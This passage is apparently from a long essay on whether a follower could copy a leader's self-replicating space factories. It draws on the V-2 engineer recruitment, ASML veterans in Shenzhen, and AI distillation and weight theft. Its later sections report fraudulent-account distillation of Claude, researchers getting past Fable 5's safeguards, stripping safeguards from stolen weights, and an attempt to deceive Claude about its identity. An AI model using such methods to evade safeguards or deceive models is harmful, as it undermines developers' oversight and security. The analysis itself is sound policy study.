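B copies the description as it stands, so the description does not have to describe itself, which would require an endless series of descriptions. It can also cover another machine, D, such as one that makes solar cells, and each copy of the whole machine then includes a D.

Von Neumann also considered a machine that would copy itself by examining its own parts. He preferred a stored description because a working machine might change while being examined. Tupolev's engineers had to copy the bomber by examining it because they had no drawings. Kew's gardeners did not have to examine the seeds they grew in 1876, because living cells carry their own description in DNA. Cells use DNA in both of the ways von Neumann described, as instructions to follow and as a text to copy, though nobody knew this at the time.

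What a captor could do would depend on which pieces it got.

| What the follower gets | Example | What it still needs before it can make copies |
|---|---|---|
| Constructor and description | A rubber seed | Materials, energy and a suitable place |
| Constructor only | A lunar factory that takes its instructions from Earth | The description |
| Description only | A stolen file | A first constructor |

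The captor of a fully closed replicator that carried its own instructions could make copies without understanding the machine, but would have to understand it to improve it. If the instructions came from Earth by radio, the captured machines would be idle. The captor could take them apart or use them as ordinary tools, but to make them replicate it would have to write the missing instructions itself.

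Real factories would probably fall somewhere in between. Nearly every living cell in a rubber tree contains the tree's whole genome, which is why a cutting can grow into a new tree, but a captured furnace might hold only the program for running itself. A factory that has to keep working when its radio link fails would need to store more of its instructions on site, which would also make it more useful to steal. The leader could encrypt those instructions or keep some back, much as seed companies sell hybrids whose saved seed does not breed true.

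### How far a captured factory would resemble a seed

A rubber tree builds all its own parts from air, water, sunlight and ordinary soil. The 1980 NASA factory design, if it could make 95% of its own mass (95% closure), would still need five tonnes of imported "vitamin" parts for each 100-tonne copy, all made to fit the leader's machines. Without those parts, a rival that captured a factory could run it for a while but could not copy it.

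Trees also maintain themselves. If a tapper cuts the bark without reaching the wood, the wound heals quickly. A lunar factory would need spare parts, software updates, and people or AI systems that could operate it and work out why it had stopped.

A rubber tree can reproduce without people, but a rubber industry needs cleared land, nurseries, tappers, roads and investors. The British already had most of these in Asia, along with botanic gardens that could spend twenty years on experiments. If such a simple replicator needed that much outside help, a captured factory would probably need more. But a factory designed to run unattended would do some of this work itself, including the mining and refining. It would also not need the six years a rubber tree takes to mature if it met the one-year target in the 1980 design.

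Someone who captured a seed factory would have far fewer chances to get it right than Wickham had with his rubber seeds. Those seeds cost the Government of India, which paid for the project, about two and a half old pence each, and the project succeeded even though about 96% of them failed. A captor who had only one factory and broke its refinery might have no second one to learn from.

The capture itself would also be much harder. Fortune could disguise himself with a change of clothes, but nobody could secretly remove a 100-tonne factory from the Moon. Seizing one on Earth before launch, or taking control of one remotely through its software, would be easier. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, a machine on the Moon still belongs to whoever sent it, so taking one would be a much more serious act than buying seeds in Brazil.

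The value of a capture depends on how early it happens. If the leader has two identical factories and loses one, the two sides are level. If it has 16 and loses one, it still has 15, and at equal growth rates the captor stays 15 times smaller. The gap widens while the captor learns to run its factory. With a doubling time of one year, three years of learning would leave the captor 120 times smaller.

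## Can a follower catch up by hiring the leader's engineers?

Anyone who captured a replicating factory would need time to learn how to run it, and would learn fastest from the people who had built it. A follower could hire those people without capturing a factory. The best-documented attempt to hire a leader's engineers began in 1945, when the countries that had defeated Germany competed for the engineers who had developed the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile. The V-2 carried a one-tonne warhead 240 kilometres and was 15 to 20 times as powerful as the largest liquid-fuelled rocket the Soviet Union had built.

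### How the Allies divided the V-2 team

Wernher von Braun, the technical director of the V-2 programme, surrendered to the American army in May 1945 along with most of his senior colleagues. According to Harrison's *New postwar branches of defence industry (1)* (2000), the Americans also removed about 100 V-2s, mostly in parts, from the underground factory at Nordhausen before the Red Army moved in, and obtained 14 tons of documents that von Braun's group had hidden in a tunnel in the Harz mountains. More than a hundred of the engineers then moved to the United States, according to Inventing Europe's *The German space program takes off around the world*.

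The Soviet Union got what was left, including ten complete V-2s and some of the missing documents, which its teams recovered from German government papers stranded in Prague. The teams tried to recruit von Braun but failed, and the only senior engineer to join them was Helmut Gröttrup, a guidance expert who did not want to leave Germany. Soviet officials therefore set up their rocket institutes in Germany, where they could offer food, housing and work close to home. By the spring of 1946, about 1,200 German rocket specialists were working for them. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Rest of the Rocket Scientists*, the main job of Gröttrup's staff was to redraw the entire V-2 and get it back into production.

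This arrangement ended early on 22 October 1946, when Soviet troops put German specialists from many fields on trains to the Soviet Union, with their families and furniture. *Serving Two Dictators* (Mick, 2010) counts about 2,300 experts. Other figures range from 3,000 to nearly 7,000, the highest of which includes families. At most about 200 were rocket specialists. Many of them had written contracts that let them resign rather than move, according to the foreword to *Gorodomlya Island*, a memoir by one of them, the aerodynamicist Werner Albring. The Soviets told them the contracts no longer counted.

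France hired roughly a hundred German engineers and technicians for a new army laboratory at Vernon in Normandy. Few of them had been prominent in the V-2 programme.

| | United States | Soviet Union | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| German rocket specialists | just over 100 | 150–200 after October 1946 | roughly 100 |
| Captured V-2s | about 100, mostly in parts | 10 complete, plus parts | some parts |
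| Germans' role | led much of the army's missile work | advised, and designed rockets that nobody built | designed engines and rockets with French staff |
| First V-2 launch | April 1946 | October 1947 | none |
| First rockets built at home | Redstone, 1953 | R-1 (V-2 copy), 1948; R-2, 1949 | Véronique, a small research rocket, 1952 |
| What became of them | most stayed | all home by the end of 1953 | some stayed for decades |

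### The best team had to wait for work

The Americans had the best German engineers, the most rockets and nearly all the documents, but they flew a large missile they had built themselves five years later than the Soviet Union did. The Redstone, which War on the Rocks describes as the first American ballistic missile, flew in 1953 with the Germans' help. Mick explains that the United States wanted German knowledge but had no programme to use it in, whereas the Soviet government had already decided to spend heavily on rockets. In 1946 Gröttrup had more influence over his work than von Braun had over his. Von Braun's group spent its first years in Texas and New Mexico, mostly helping the army to fire captured V-2s.

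Von Braun kept the group together through these years, so it was still intact when the funding came. A rocket derived from the Redstone launched the first American satellite in 1958, and the team later developed the Saturn V, which took astronauts to the Moon. But the United States had other rocket engineers. The company Convair developed Atlas, the first American intercontinental missile, largely without von Braun's group.

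France waited even longer for the main benefit of hiring German engineers. In 1948 it dropped a plan for an enlarged V-2 as too expensive. The laboratory at Vernon later supplied the first-stage engine for the rocket that launched France's first satellite in 1965. Heinz Bringer, one of the Germans who stayed, led the design of the engine that powered the first Ariane rocket in 1979, more than thirty years after France had hired him. A follower could not wait that long while the leader's industry grew exponentially.

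### What the Soviet Union did with its Germans

Soviet officials planned from the start to learn from the Germans and then do without them. On 31 August 1946, seven weeks before the deportation, the armaments ministry created a branch of its new rocket institute on Gorodomlya, an island in a lake between Moscow and Leningrad. According to RussianSpaceWeb, the branch was meant to employ the Germans while keeping them away from the institute's other work. Barbed wire surrounded the island, and the Germans could leave only with a guard.

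In the autumn of 1947 Soviet and German engineers launched 11 V-2s from the steppe near the Volga. Five reached the target, about the same success rate as in the war. A year later engineers under Sergei Korolev, the chief designer of long-range missiles, tested the R-1, a V-2 made from Soviet parts with a better tail and guidance system. Seven of the 12 reached the target. In the middle of 1949 Korolev's team successfully tested the R-2, which could fly 600 kilometres and released its warhead in flight.

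The Germans on the island were designing the R-10 missile and did not know that Korolev was already working on a similar one. Dmitry Ustinov, the armaments minister, could not afford to build both. According to Harrison, national pride kept Ustinov from putting Korolev under a German, and Korolev refused to have the Germans under him. Korolev had lost six years of rocket work to imprisonment under Stalin, and came out to find that the Germans had built what he had only dreamed of. Ustinov gave the Germans increasingly unimportant work and then sent them home.

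By that time many of the German specialists had stopped trying. At first they thought hard work would get them home to Germany, but when they finished a project they received a bonus and a new target. According to Mick, some engineers on Gorodomlya began to hold back their output in 1947 and 1948. After 1949 many leading German scientists in the Soviet Union refused new responsibilities. Most of their colleagues did what their jobs required but stopped offering ideas, since an engineer with good ideas was likely to have to stay longer. At another institute, thirteen Germans stayed away from work for a week in 1949 when their contracts ran out and the director ignored their demand to go home.

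Some of the engineers had been reluctant to share their knowledge with Soviet colleagues even in Germany, when they were still working voluntarily, because it was all they had to bargain with. A follower's recruits would have the same reason to teach slowly unless their pay or freedom depended on how well others learned.

### How much did the Soviet missile programme owe them?

When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, many Western newspapers credited the captured Germans, while East German newspapers denied that Germans had played any part. Albring thought both were exaggerating. He considered the rocket that launched Sputnik a Soviet design, and said only that his German colleagues had "supported and helped".

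Historians are similarly divided. Antony Sutton, who wrote a multivolume history of Soviet technology, traced most Soviet machinery to Western originals. Soviet writers emphasised their own country's rockets of the 1930s. Irina Suslina, a former student of Albring's, later studied the records on Gorodomlya, and the publisher of Albring's memoir presents her findings as evidence that the Germans contributed more than the Russians had acknowledged. But finding a German drawing in an archive does not prove that Korolev's engineers used it.

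Harrison takes a middle position. He thinks the most valuable thing the Soviet Union got from Germany was the knowledge that such a large missile could work, followed by the rockets, documents and factories, and lastly the engineers. He argues that the Soviet Union already had capable rocket engineers, so it needed an example to follow more than it needed people, and that the Germans' skill had belonged mainly to the team, which the deportation and the secrecy broke up.

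This ranking probably undervalues the engineers a little. They had already spent more than a year in Germany working next to Soviet specialists, who had orders to learn from them. If the specialists succeeded, the Germans had less left to teach by the time they reached the island. Their poor results there are also weak evidence of what Korolev could have got from them if he had wanted their help.

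Harrison does not estimate how many years the Soviet Union saved, but his dates allow a rough estimate. The Germans conceived the V-2 in 1936 and first flew it successfully in 1942. Harrison thinks they could have been ready to test it in 1940 if Hitler had not expected the war to end too soon for the missile to be useful. The R-1 flew about three and a half years after Soviet specialists began arriving in Germany. If the Soviet Union would otherwise have needed as long as the Germans, it saved between six months and two and a half years. If the leader's industry doubled every year, saving that much time would cut the leader's size advantage by a factor of 1.4 to about 6.

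The estimate covers rockets, documents and people together, and nobody can separate their contributions. It may also be too low. Harrison considers it improbable that Soviet engineers would have gone straight for a big ballistic missile on their own, so without the German example they might have started years later.

### Recruits from a slave-labour programme

The V-2 factory at Nordhausen depended on prisoners from the Dora concentration camp. About 60,000 people passed through Dora and its subcamps, and about 20,000 of them died. The leading rocket engineers visited the tunnels regularly and saw how the prisoners lived. Mick writes that Walter Dornberger, who ran the programme for the German army, and Arthur Rudolph, a senior member of von Braun's team, had explicitly asked for prisoners.

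Both men later worked in America, Dornberger at Bell Aircraft and Rudolph as manager of the Saturn V programme. In 1984 Rudolph left the country and gave up his citizenship rather than face a legal case over his part in the forced labour. The historian Douglas O'Reagan writes that American policymakers put moral qualms aside because they wanted every possible advantage over the Soviet Union.

Physics Today's *Physicists as reparations* distinguishes two American motives, which officials called "exploitation" (using what the Germans knew) and "denial" (keeping them away from the Soviet Union). Denial became the stronger motive as relations with the Soviets got worse. According to National Geographic, American officials also worried that France would poach the best scientists. This made it hard to reject anyone, since an engineer with a terrible record could still be useful to a rival.

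Some people objected at the time. In *Wernher von Braun's "Rocket Team" and America's Military-Industrial Complex*, an essay published by Library of Social Science, the historian Brian Crim writes that the first American reports on the team described its arrogance, duplicity and ideology with remarkable accuracy. He adds that in the summer of 1945 it was not yet obvious that the benefits of recruiting the team would be worth it.

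The Soviet Union was no more scrupulous. Its industrial ministries cared about research results and very little about politics. In April 1948, some of the Germans at one of its factories celebrated Hitler's birthday. It also held its recruits for years against their will. A country that feared a rival's lead in space industry would become permanent would have a strong motive to make similar compromises.

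### Former ASML engineers in Shenzhen

The most important current case concerns the machines that print the finest circuits on chips. They fire lasers at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, which turns the tin into a plasma that gives off extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Mirrors focus the light on a silicon wafer. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines commercially, and it has never sold one to a customer in China. In 2018, the United States began pressing the Dutch government to block such sales.

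Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year. Chinese-born engineers who had recently retired from ASML helped build it under aliases. One was surprised to receive an identity card in a false name with his signing bonus, and once inside he recognised former colleagues who also had aliases. In 2019 China had launched a drive to recruit chip experts abroad, offering signing bonuses from 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) and help with buying a home. One recruit, Lin Nan, had been ASML's head of light source technology. His team in Shanghai filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months.

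The project also salvaged parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediary companies that hid the real buyer. It used restricted components from Japan's Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates took apart and reassembled parts from lithography machines, with a camera filming each desk and a bonus for anyone who succeeded. People with knowledge of the project told Reuters that reverse engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans.

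The prototype fills most of a factory floor and is much larger than ASML's machines, which are about the size of a school bus. It produced EUV light but no working chips. The main obstacle was the optics, which ASML gets from the German company Zeiss. The mirrors are so smooth that if one were as large as the Earth, its biggest bump would be the size of a toy car, according to heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*.

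The Chinese government wanted working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML had its first prototype in 2001, and chipmakers began commercial production with its machines in 2018 and 2019. If the Chinese team produces chips in 2030, it will have taken about 5 years from prototype to chips, compared with ASML's 17 or 18. But ASML's figure runs to commercial production, and a prototype that prints a few working chips is still far from a machine that runs day and night in a factory.

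Publicly reported progress in 2026 was slow. In August the prototype had not yet produced any chips, according to James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. In October the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex presented a 15-watt EUV light source that it said was 90% Chinese-made. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, put it three to five years from mass production. ASML's sources had about that power around 2012 and took roughly five more years to reach the 250 watts that chipmakers needed. By this measure that timetable is possible, but it covers only the light source.

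Experts in South Korea were more doubtful and did not expect China to have a commercially viable machine within ten years, according to Jo (2026) in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, said that a Korean company could make similar claims about a light source it had built for inspection equipment, but that the claims would mean little for chip production. He suspected that China was publicising prototypes partly to persuade the United States that export controls were pointless.

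The six years between 2030 and late 2036 matter because a leader whose industry doubled every year would grow 64-fold in that time.

China is further along with an older technology, immersion lithography, which uses deep ultraviolet light and a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. Potkin's *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* cited a source in July 2026 who said that a state-owned Shanghai company, Aishengna, was leading production of the machines. Aishengna had taken in teams from two earlier Chinese lithography companies. The plan was to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, whereas ASML makes about 130 a year. The Chinese machines needed more testing and were far from matching ASML's.

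They also contained parts from ASML's own supplier. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the flagship Chinese immersion machine has projection lenses from Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. ASML has sold immersion machines since about 2004. More than twenty years later, China could design and assemble one but apparently could not make a good enough lens for it.

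### When hiring works

One good engineer can be enough if the technology is simple. In 1789 Samuel Slater, who had apprenticed in an English cotton mill, sailed to New York without any drawings. By the end of 1790 he had a water-powered spinning mill running in Rhode Island. One person could understand every machine in such a mill, and local mechanics could make the parts.

Nobody could know a whole replicator that well. Suppose, for illustration, that its closure know-how is spread evenly across 50 specialities. A follower that could choose its recruits would need at least 50, one for each speciality. If it had to take whoever was willing to come, it would need about 225 on average to cover them all. It would do better to recruit a team that had already worked together, as the Americans did with von Braun's, because the members would also know whom to ask about what.

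A complete team still needs an industry that can build what it designs. Kurt Tank, who had designed some of Germany's best wartime fighters, moved to Argentina in 1947 with dozens of colleagues. Their jet fighter was flying by 1950, but Argentina built only five. Tank then went to India and led the design of another fighter, the Marut. India built 147, but could neither make nor buy a powerful enough engine, so the aircraft, which was meant to fly well above the speed of sound, could barely reach it. The Soviet Union did much better with second-rank engineers because it had its own rocket designers, its own factories and a minister who wanted missiles.

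China resembles the Soviet Union more than Argentina in this respect. Thousands of engineers work on its lithography programme, and the electronics company Huawei coordinates the suppliers and gets chipmakers to try their machines. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, told the Financial Times that a prototype achieves nothing by itself and that the work needs a "central orchestrating power". China also puts its ASML veterans at the centre of the project and treats them much better than the Soviet Union treated its Germans. Even so, the veterans have not been able to make up for the missing mirrors.

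Recruits from a space industry would face the same limit with vitamin parts. They might know which chip controls the leader's furnaces and still have no supplier for it. They would be most useful for the tacit part of closure know-how, such as which machine to start first and which faults to ignore. A follower would therefore gain most from them if it already had chips, launches and a half-working factory.

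How recently the engineers left would also matter. If the leader keeps redesigning its replicator, an engineer who retired five years ago won't know the current machines. Older knowledge would still be useful, because a follower needs to know how the first seed started up, and the engineers who did that work may be the first to retire.

### How leaders try to keep their engineers

Britain tried forbidding skilled workers to leave. From 1718, a skilled worker who practised his trade abroad and ignored an order to return could lose his property and nationality, and anyone who recruited him could go to prison. Slater got out by hiding his occupation. Parliament repealed the ban in 1824, by which time many other workers had left too.

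Modern democracies mostly rely on narrower rules. In October 2022 the United States barred its citizens and residents from helping to make advanced chips in China without a licence, and American staff quickly stopped work at several Chinese companies. Taiwan requires people who have worked on certain government-funded technologies to get permission before they travel to China. The Netherlands is preparing rules that would require research institutions to screen staff before giving them access to sensitive technology. Screening comes too late for people who already know the secrets. A rule that singled out Chinese-born staff would be unfair to the great majority who would never pass anything on, and it might persuade some of them to leave.

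Companies depend mainly on contracts, which are hard to enforce across borders. ASML's employees sign confidentiality agreements, but European privacy law limits how closely the company can track them after they leave. In 2019 ASML won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer it accused of stealing trade secrets. He filed for bankruptcy and, according to court documents cited by Reuters, kept working in Beijing with support from the Chinese government. When the Shenzhen project became public, one China watcher called it a "massive security failure" by the Dutch authorities, according to Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025).

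Courts can also be too slow. Liang Mong-song, a leading researcher at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, left in 2009 and joined its Korean rival Samsung in 2011. TSMC sued, and in August 2015 Taiwan's highest court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of that year. By then Samsung was already mass-producing a new generation of chips. In 2017 Liang moved to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, which began producing chips of a similar generation two years later.

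A leader can instead limit how much any one person knows. ASML lets only selected employees see its EUV information, and Huawei keeps its chip teams apart so that none learns what the others are doing. But separating teams makes faults harder to trace when they cross from one team's machines to another's, as they often would in a replicator. A factory that ran with very few people would give a follower fewer engineers to recruit, though the follower might then try to obtain the AI systems that ran the factory.

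Paying people to stay may work better than punishing them for leaving. The Shenzhen project looked for recent retirees because they had fewer professional ties to hold them back. A leader could offer such people a generous pension on condition that they did not work for a rival. Even a temporary restriction would help. If the leader's industry doubled every year, delaying a key engineer's move by two years would let the industry grow fourfold before the follower learned what that engineer knew.

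## Could AI systems supply the missing know-how?

A human engineer takes years to train and can do only one job at a time. A trained AI model is a file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run thousands of copies. A follower short of engineers could train its own model, teach a model to imitate the leader's, or steal the leader's model.

Today's commercial AI models learned mostly from published text and code, so they have general engineering skill. They cannot have learned closure know-how, because nobody has a working replicator to learn it from. An AI that had run a leader's factories for years would be much more useful to a follower, since it might have learned from thousands of faults and repairs that nobody documented.

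### Training its own model

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very long calculation whose results depend on billions or trillions of stored numbers called weights. Developers first adjust the weights until the network is good at predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection. They then have it attempt tasks such as programming, and adjust the weights again to favour whatever worked. Training takes many specialised chips and a lot of electricity, but the main ideas behind it are public.

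Followers in AI have stayed fairly close to the leaders. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to use, were on average about three months behind the best models of any kind. It also estimated that Chinese models had been about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023. In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) put European companies 6 to 12 months behind the frontier and noted that Europe hosts only 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. These estimates probably understate the gaps, because leading companies often have stronger models that they have not released.

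If a seven-month gap in AI delayed a follower's factory by seven months, a leader whose industry doubled every year would end up with 1.5 times as much industry as the follower. Most of the lags in earlier technologies would leave the follower much further behind. But this estimate assumes AI keeps improving at a steady pace. If AI were rapidly speeding up AI research, the same seven months could separate a model that can design a refinery from one that can't.

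### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The follower sends the leader's model many questions in the area it wants to copy, such as programming. It throws out the poor answers and trains its own model to produce the good ones. It can also use the leader's model to grade its own model's work. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission.

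American companies have accused Chinese ones of distilling their models on a growing scale. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs, according to Just Security. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to query its model, Claude. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports far higher counts that Anthropic gave later.

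| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | up to February 2026 | over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | up to February 2026 | over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | up to February 2026 | over 13 million |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | over 12.1 million |

At its July rate, DeepSeek would have matched its total from the February report in about four hours. Some of the increase may come from better detection. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* (2026) reports that Anthropic had counted only 28.8 million exchanges by Alibaba between April and June in a June letter to two American senators.

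Distillers can switch targets quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The NSA, CISA and FBI allege in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and the advisory came out on 8 September, so Moonshot would have had to collect the data in under three months.

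The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and say that it greatly shortens development, but they do not estimate by how much. They also list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But both came out after mid-2025, and months after the first versions of R1 and V3, so at most they could have helped with later updates. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation.

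An experiment by Anthropic is a better guide to how much the companies gained than the number of exchanges, which reflects only how hard they tried. Anthropic trained one model on the full written reasoning that Claude Opus 4.8 produced before each answer, and another on summaries of that reasoning. The first scored 80.4% on a test of fixing bugs in real software and the second scored 71.8%, according to 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*. Training on the full reasoning instead of summaries therefore raised the score by 8.6 percentage points, much as visitors to a laboratory with a working laser learned more than readers of its papers.

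Anthropic now tries to hide that reasoning from distillers. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that new methods have cut the data distillers can harvest by 90% to 99%. The company also turned away trillions of tokens of paying traffic, tokens being the short pieces of text that models read and write. If followers have relied heavily on distillation to keep up, the gap between them and the leaders should widen over the next year or so, unless distillers move to models with weaker defences.

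The three agencies also advised American companies to subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers. A follower can often catch a bad software answer by running the code, but an altered recipe for a lunar alloy might look fine until a bearing made from it failed months later.

### Stealing the weights

A thief who copies the weights gets the whole model, including abilities that someone distilling it never thought to ask about. The thief has to break into the developer's systems or persuade an insider to help, then move the file out. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up about a terabyte, a fiftieth of what Chinese hackers took from Pentagon servers. A connection of one gigabit a second could transfer that in a little over two hours. The thief then needs enough chips to run the model, and can retrain it for their own purposes and remove any safeguards.

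Some AI developers have already lost control of model weights by sharing them. In 2023 Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers, but somebody posted the weights online within about a week. The French company Mistral shared an early version of one of its models with a customer, whose employee leaked it in early 2024. Neither leak was a theft from a well-guarded laboratory.

In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which describes 38 ways to steal a model's weights, including bribing staff, breaking into the building and tampering with equipment before it arrives. The report sets out five levels of security, the highest of which should withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states. Nevo and colleagues thought that no developer could reach that level yet, and that reaching it would probably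 require help from national security agencies. They recommended keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer people access to them.

A follower that stole a model might still lack the know-how it wanted. If the leader kept its factory records in a separate database that the AI consulted while it worked, the stolen weights would contain engineering skill but not those records. The stolen copy would also stop learning from the leader's factories after the theft.

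### Can a government withhold AI?

A follower could instead rent the leader's AI, if the leader's government allowed it. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration dropped it in May before companies had to comply. American export controls also did not cover large-scale distillation as of June 2026, according to *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

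The United States briefly put export controls on Claude Fable 5, as Binder mentions. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order arrived on 12 June, three days after the model's release. It barred all foreign nationals, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*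 (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

The government issued the order because it was worried that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find flaws in software, not because it wanted to protect an industrial lead. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, so the order denied foreign hackers little that they could not get elsewhere. But it shows how quickly a government can act. A follower whose engineers and furnaces depended on a rented American model would have lost it that evening, without knowing when it would return.

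### Does AI weaken the tacit-knowledge barrier?

AI systems seem to have learned much that experts rarely write down. In April 2025 the research organisation SecureBio and its collaborators published a test of 322 questions about problems in virology laboratories, chosen because the answers were hard to find online. Expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 44%. Perhaps much of this knowledge was scattered through thousands of papers and forum posts, too many for one person to read, and was never really tacit.

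But an AI system can answer questions well without giving beginners the practical skill to do the work. In a trial published by the research organisation Active Site in February 2026, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on a series of biology tasks. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about 7% of the others. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, and today's models would probably help them more.

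A follower might use robots to do the manual work. In a project that OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported in February 2026, GPT-5 designed experiments for an automated laboratory that makes proteins without living cells. The laboratory tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures, and the project cut the cost of production by 40%. People still prepared and loaded the materials. The experiments also took place in tiny wells on standard plastic plates, so a failed one cost very little, whereas a failed experiment in a lunar refinery could destroy the only furnace.

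An automated laboratory can also misidentify what it has made. In 2023 researchers at Berkeley reported that their robotic laboratory had made 41 new inorganic compounds in 17 days. Outside chemists reviewed the data and concluded that it had probably made no new ones, and that its software had misinterpreted the X-ray measurements used to identify its products. A follower that let AI run its smelters would need a reliable way to check the metal.

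Once a robot has learned a skill, its owner can copy that skill to every similar robot. Binder notes that developers train robots on recordings of people operating machines by remote control, and that robots trained this way can already fold laundry and assemble boxes. In the scheme proposed by Metzger and colleagues, people on Earth would also operate the first lunar robots by remote control. If the leader recorded all the operators' movements, it would turn their tacit knowledge into a file that a follower could steal.

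AI has improved more slowly at physical work than at computer work. Negele and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that models still did badly at tasks that need tacit knowledge or long-term planning, and that impressive robot demonstrations often had a hidden human operator. In August 2026 Binder still found AI agents clumsy, and compared watching Claude run a small shop to watching a child run a lemonade stand.

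AI could also help a follower reconstruct a process from traces in the product. A bar of the leader's metal contains impurities that depend on the ore, the furnace lining and the temperature. Metallurgists can already infer some of these conditions, and an AI could compare the bar with thousands of simulated processes. It could also work out which tolerances matter, and might have shown the British laboratory that its laser electrodes did not need such exact machining. But several processes can leave the same traces, so the follower would have to try them to find out which one worked.

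The need for trials limits how much fast thinking can achieve. In the earlier example, repairing 100 gaps in a stolen design took almost six years, while a leader that doubled every year grew about 54-fold. Each three-week repair might consist of three six-day trials, each followed by a day of thinking. An AI that thought instantly but needed just as many trials would finish in about five years, while the leader grew about 30-fold. If the AI also chose well enough to need only one trial per gap, it would finish in 20 months, while the leader grew about threefold.

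AI would therefore help a follower most by reducing the number of trials it needs, but this requires good data. Only the leader has records of some of that data, such as how a gearbox wears after three years in lunar dust or how far machine tools drift over five generations. A simulation can estimate these things, but the follower won't know whether to trust the estimates until its own machines have run for as long.

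### Would an industry run by AI leak less?

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that AI could make a leader harder to copy. He imagined several projects that each publish some of their discoveries and keep the rest secret. Every project can use what the others publish, so the one with the most secrets is ahead, even if the rest of the world together discovers more than it does. How long it stays ahead depends on how quickly its secrets get out.

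Kokotajlo expected AI to speed up research far more than it would speed up leaks, because spies and disloyal employees would still work at a human pace. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but still tested its first bomb four years after the United States. If technology moved a hundred times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, a lead of under four months would equal about 30 years of progress at the old speed. He was not very confident in his claim about leaks, and wrote that he would like someone to study the question in depth.

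This part of the argument is strongest if the follower has no good AI. A follower with AI almost as good as the leader's could also analyse and copy much faster than people can, so its copying would speed up along with the leader's research. How far it fell behind would then depend on how much better the leader's models were.

Kokotajlo has since gone further, arguing that once AI does the sensitive work, the number of people who know the secrets could drop to almost zero. He adds that nobody can plant a human spy in a workforce of AI systems inside a data centre. If he is right, a follower could not recruit the leader's retired engineers, as the Shenzhen project did with ASML's, because the leader would have employed hardly any.

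He is probably right that bribery and recruitment would become rarer, but a single leak could be much worse. In the earlier example, a follower that took whoever was willing to come needed about 225 recruits to cover 50 specialities, but one stolen model might cover all 50. The few people who still ran the leader's computers would also be more valuable to a spy than any engineer, since one of them might be able to copy everything.

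AI workers are also vulnerable to deception. According to the three American agencies, MiniMax tried to convince Claude that it was a MiniMax product. Someone who lies to human engineers in this way may get caught after a few attempts, but someone with access to an AI system can try thousands of versions of the same lie.

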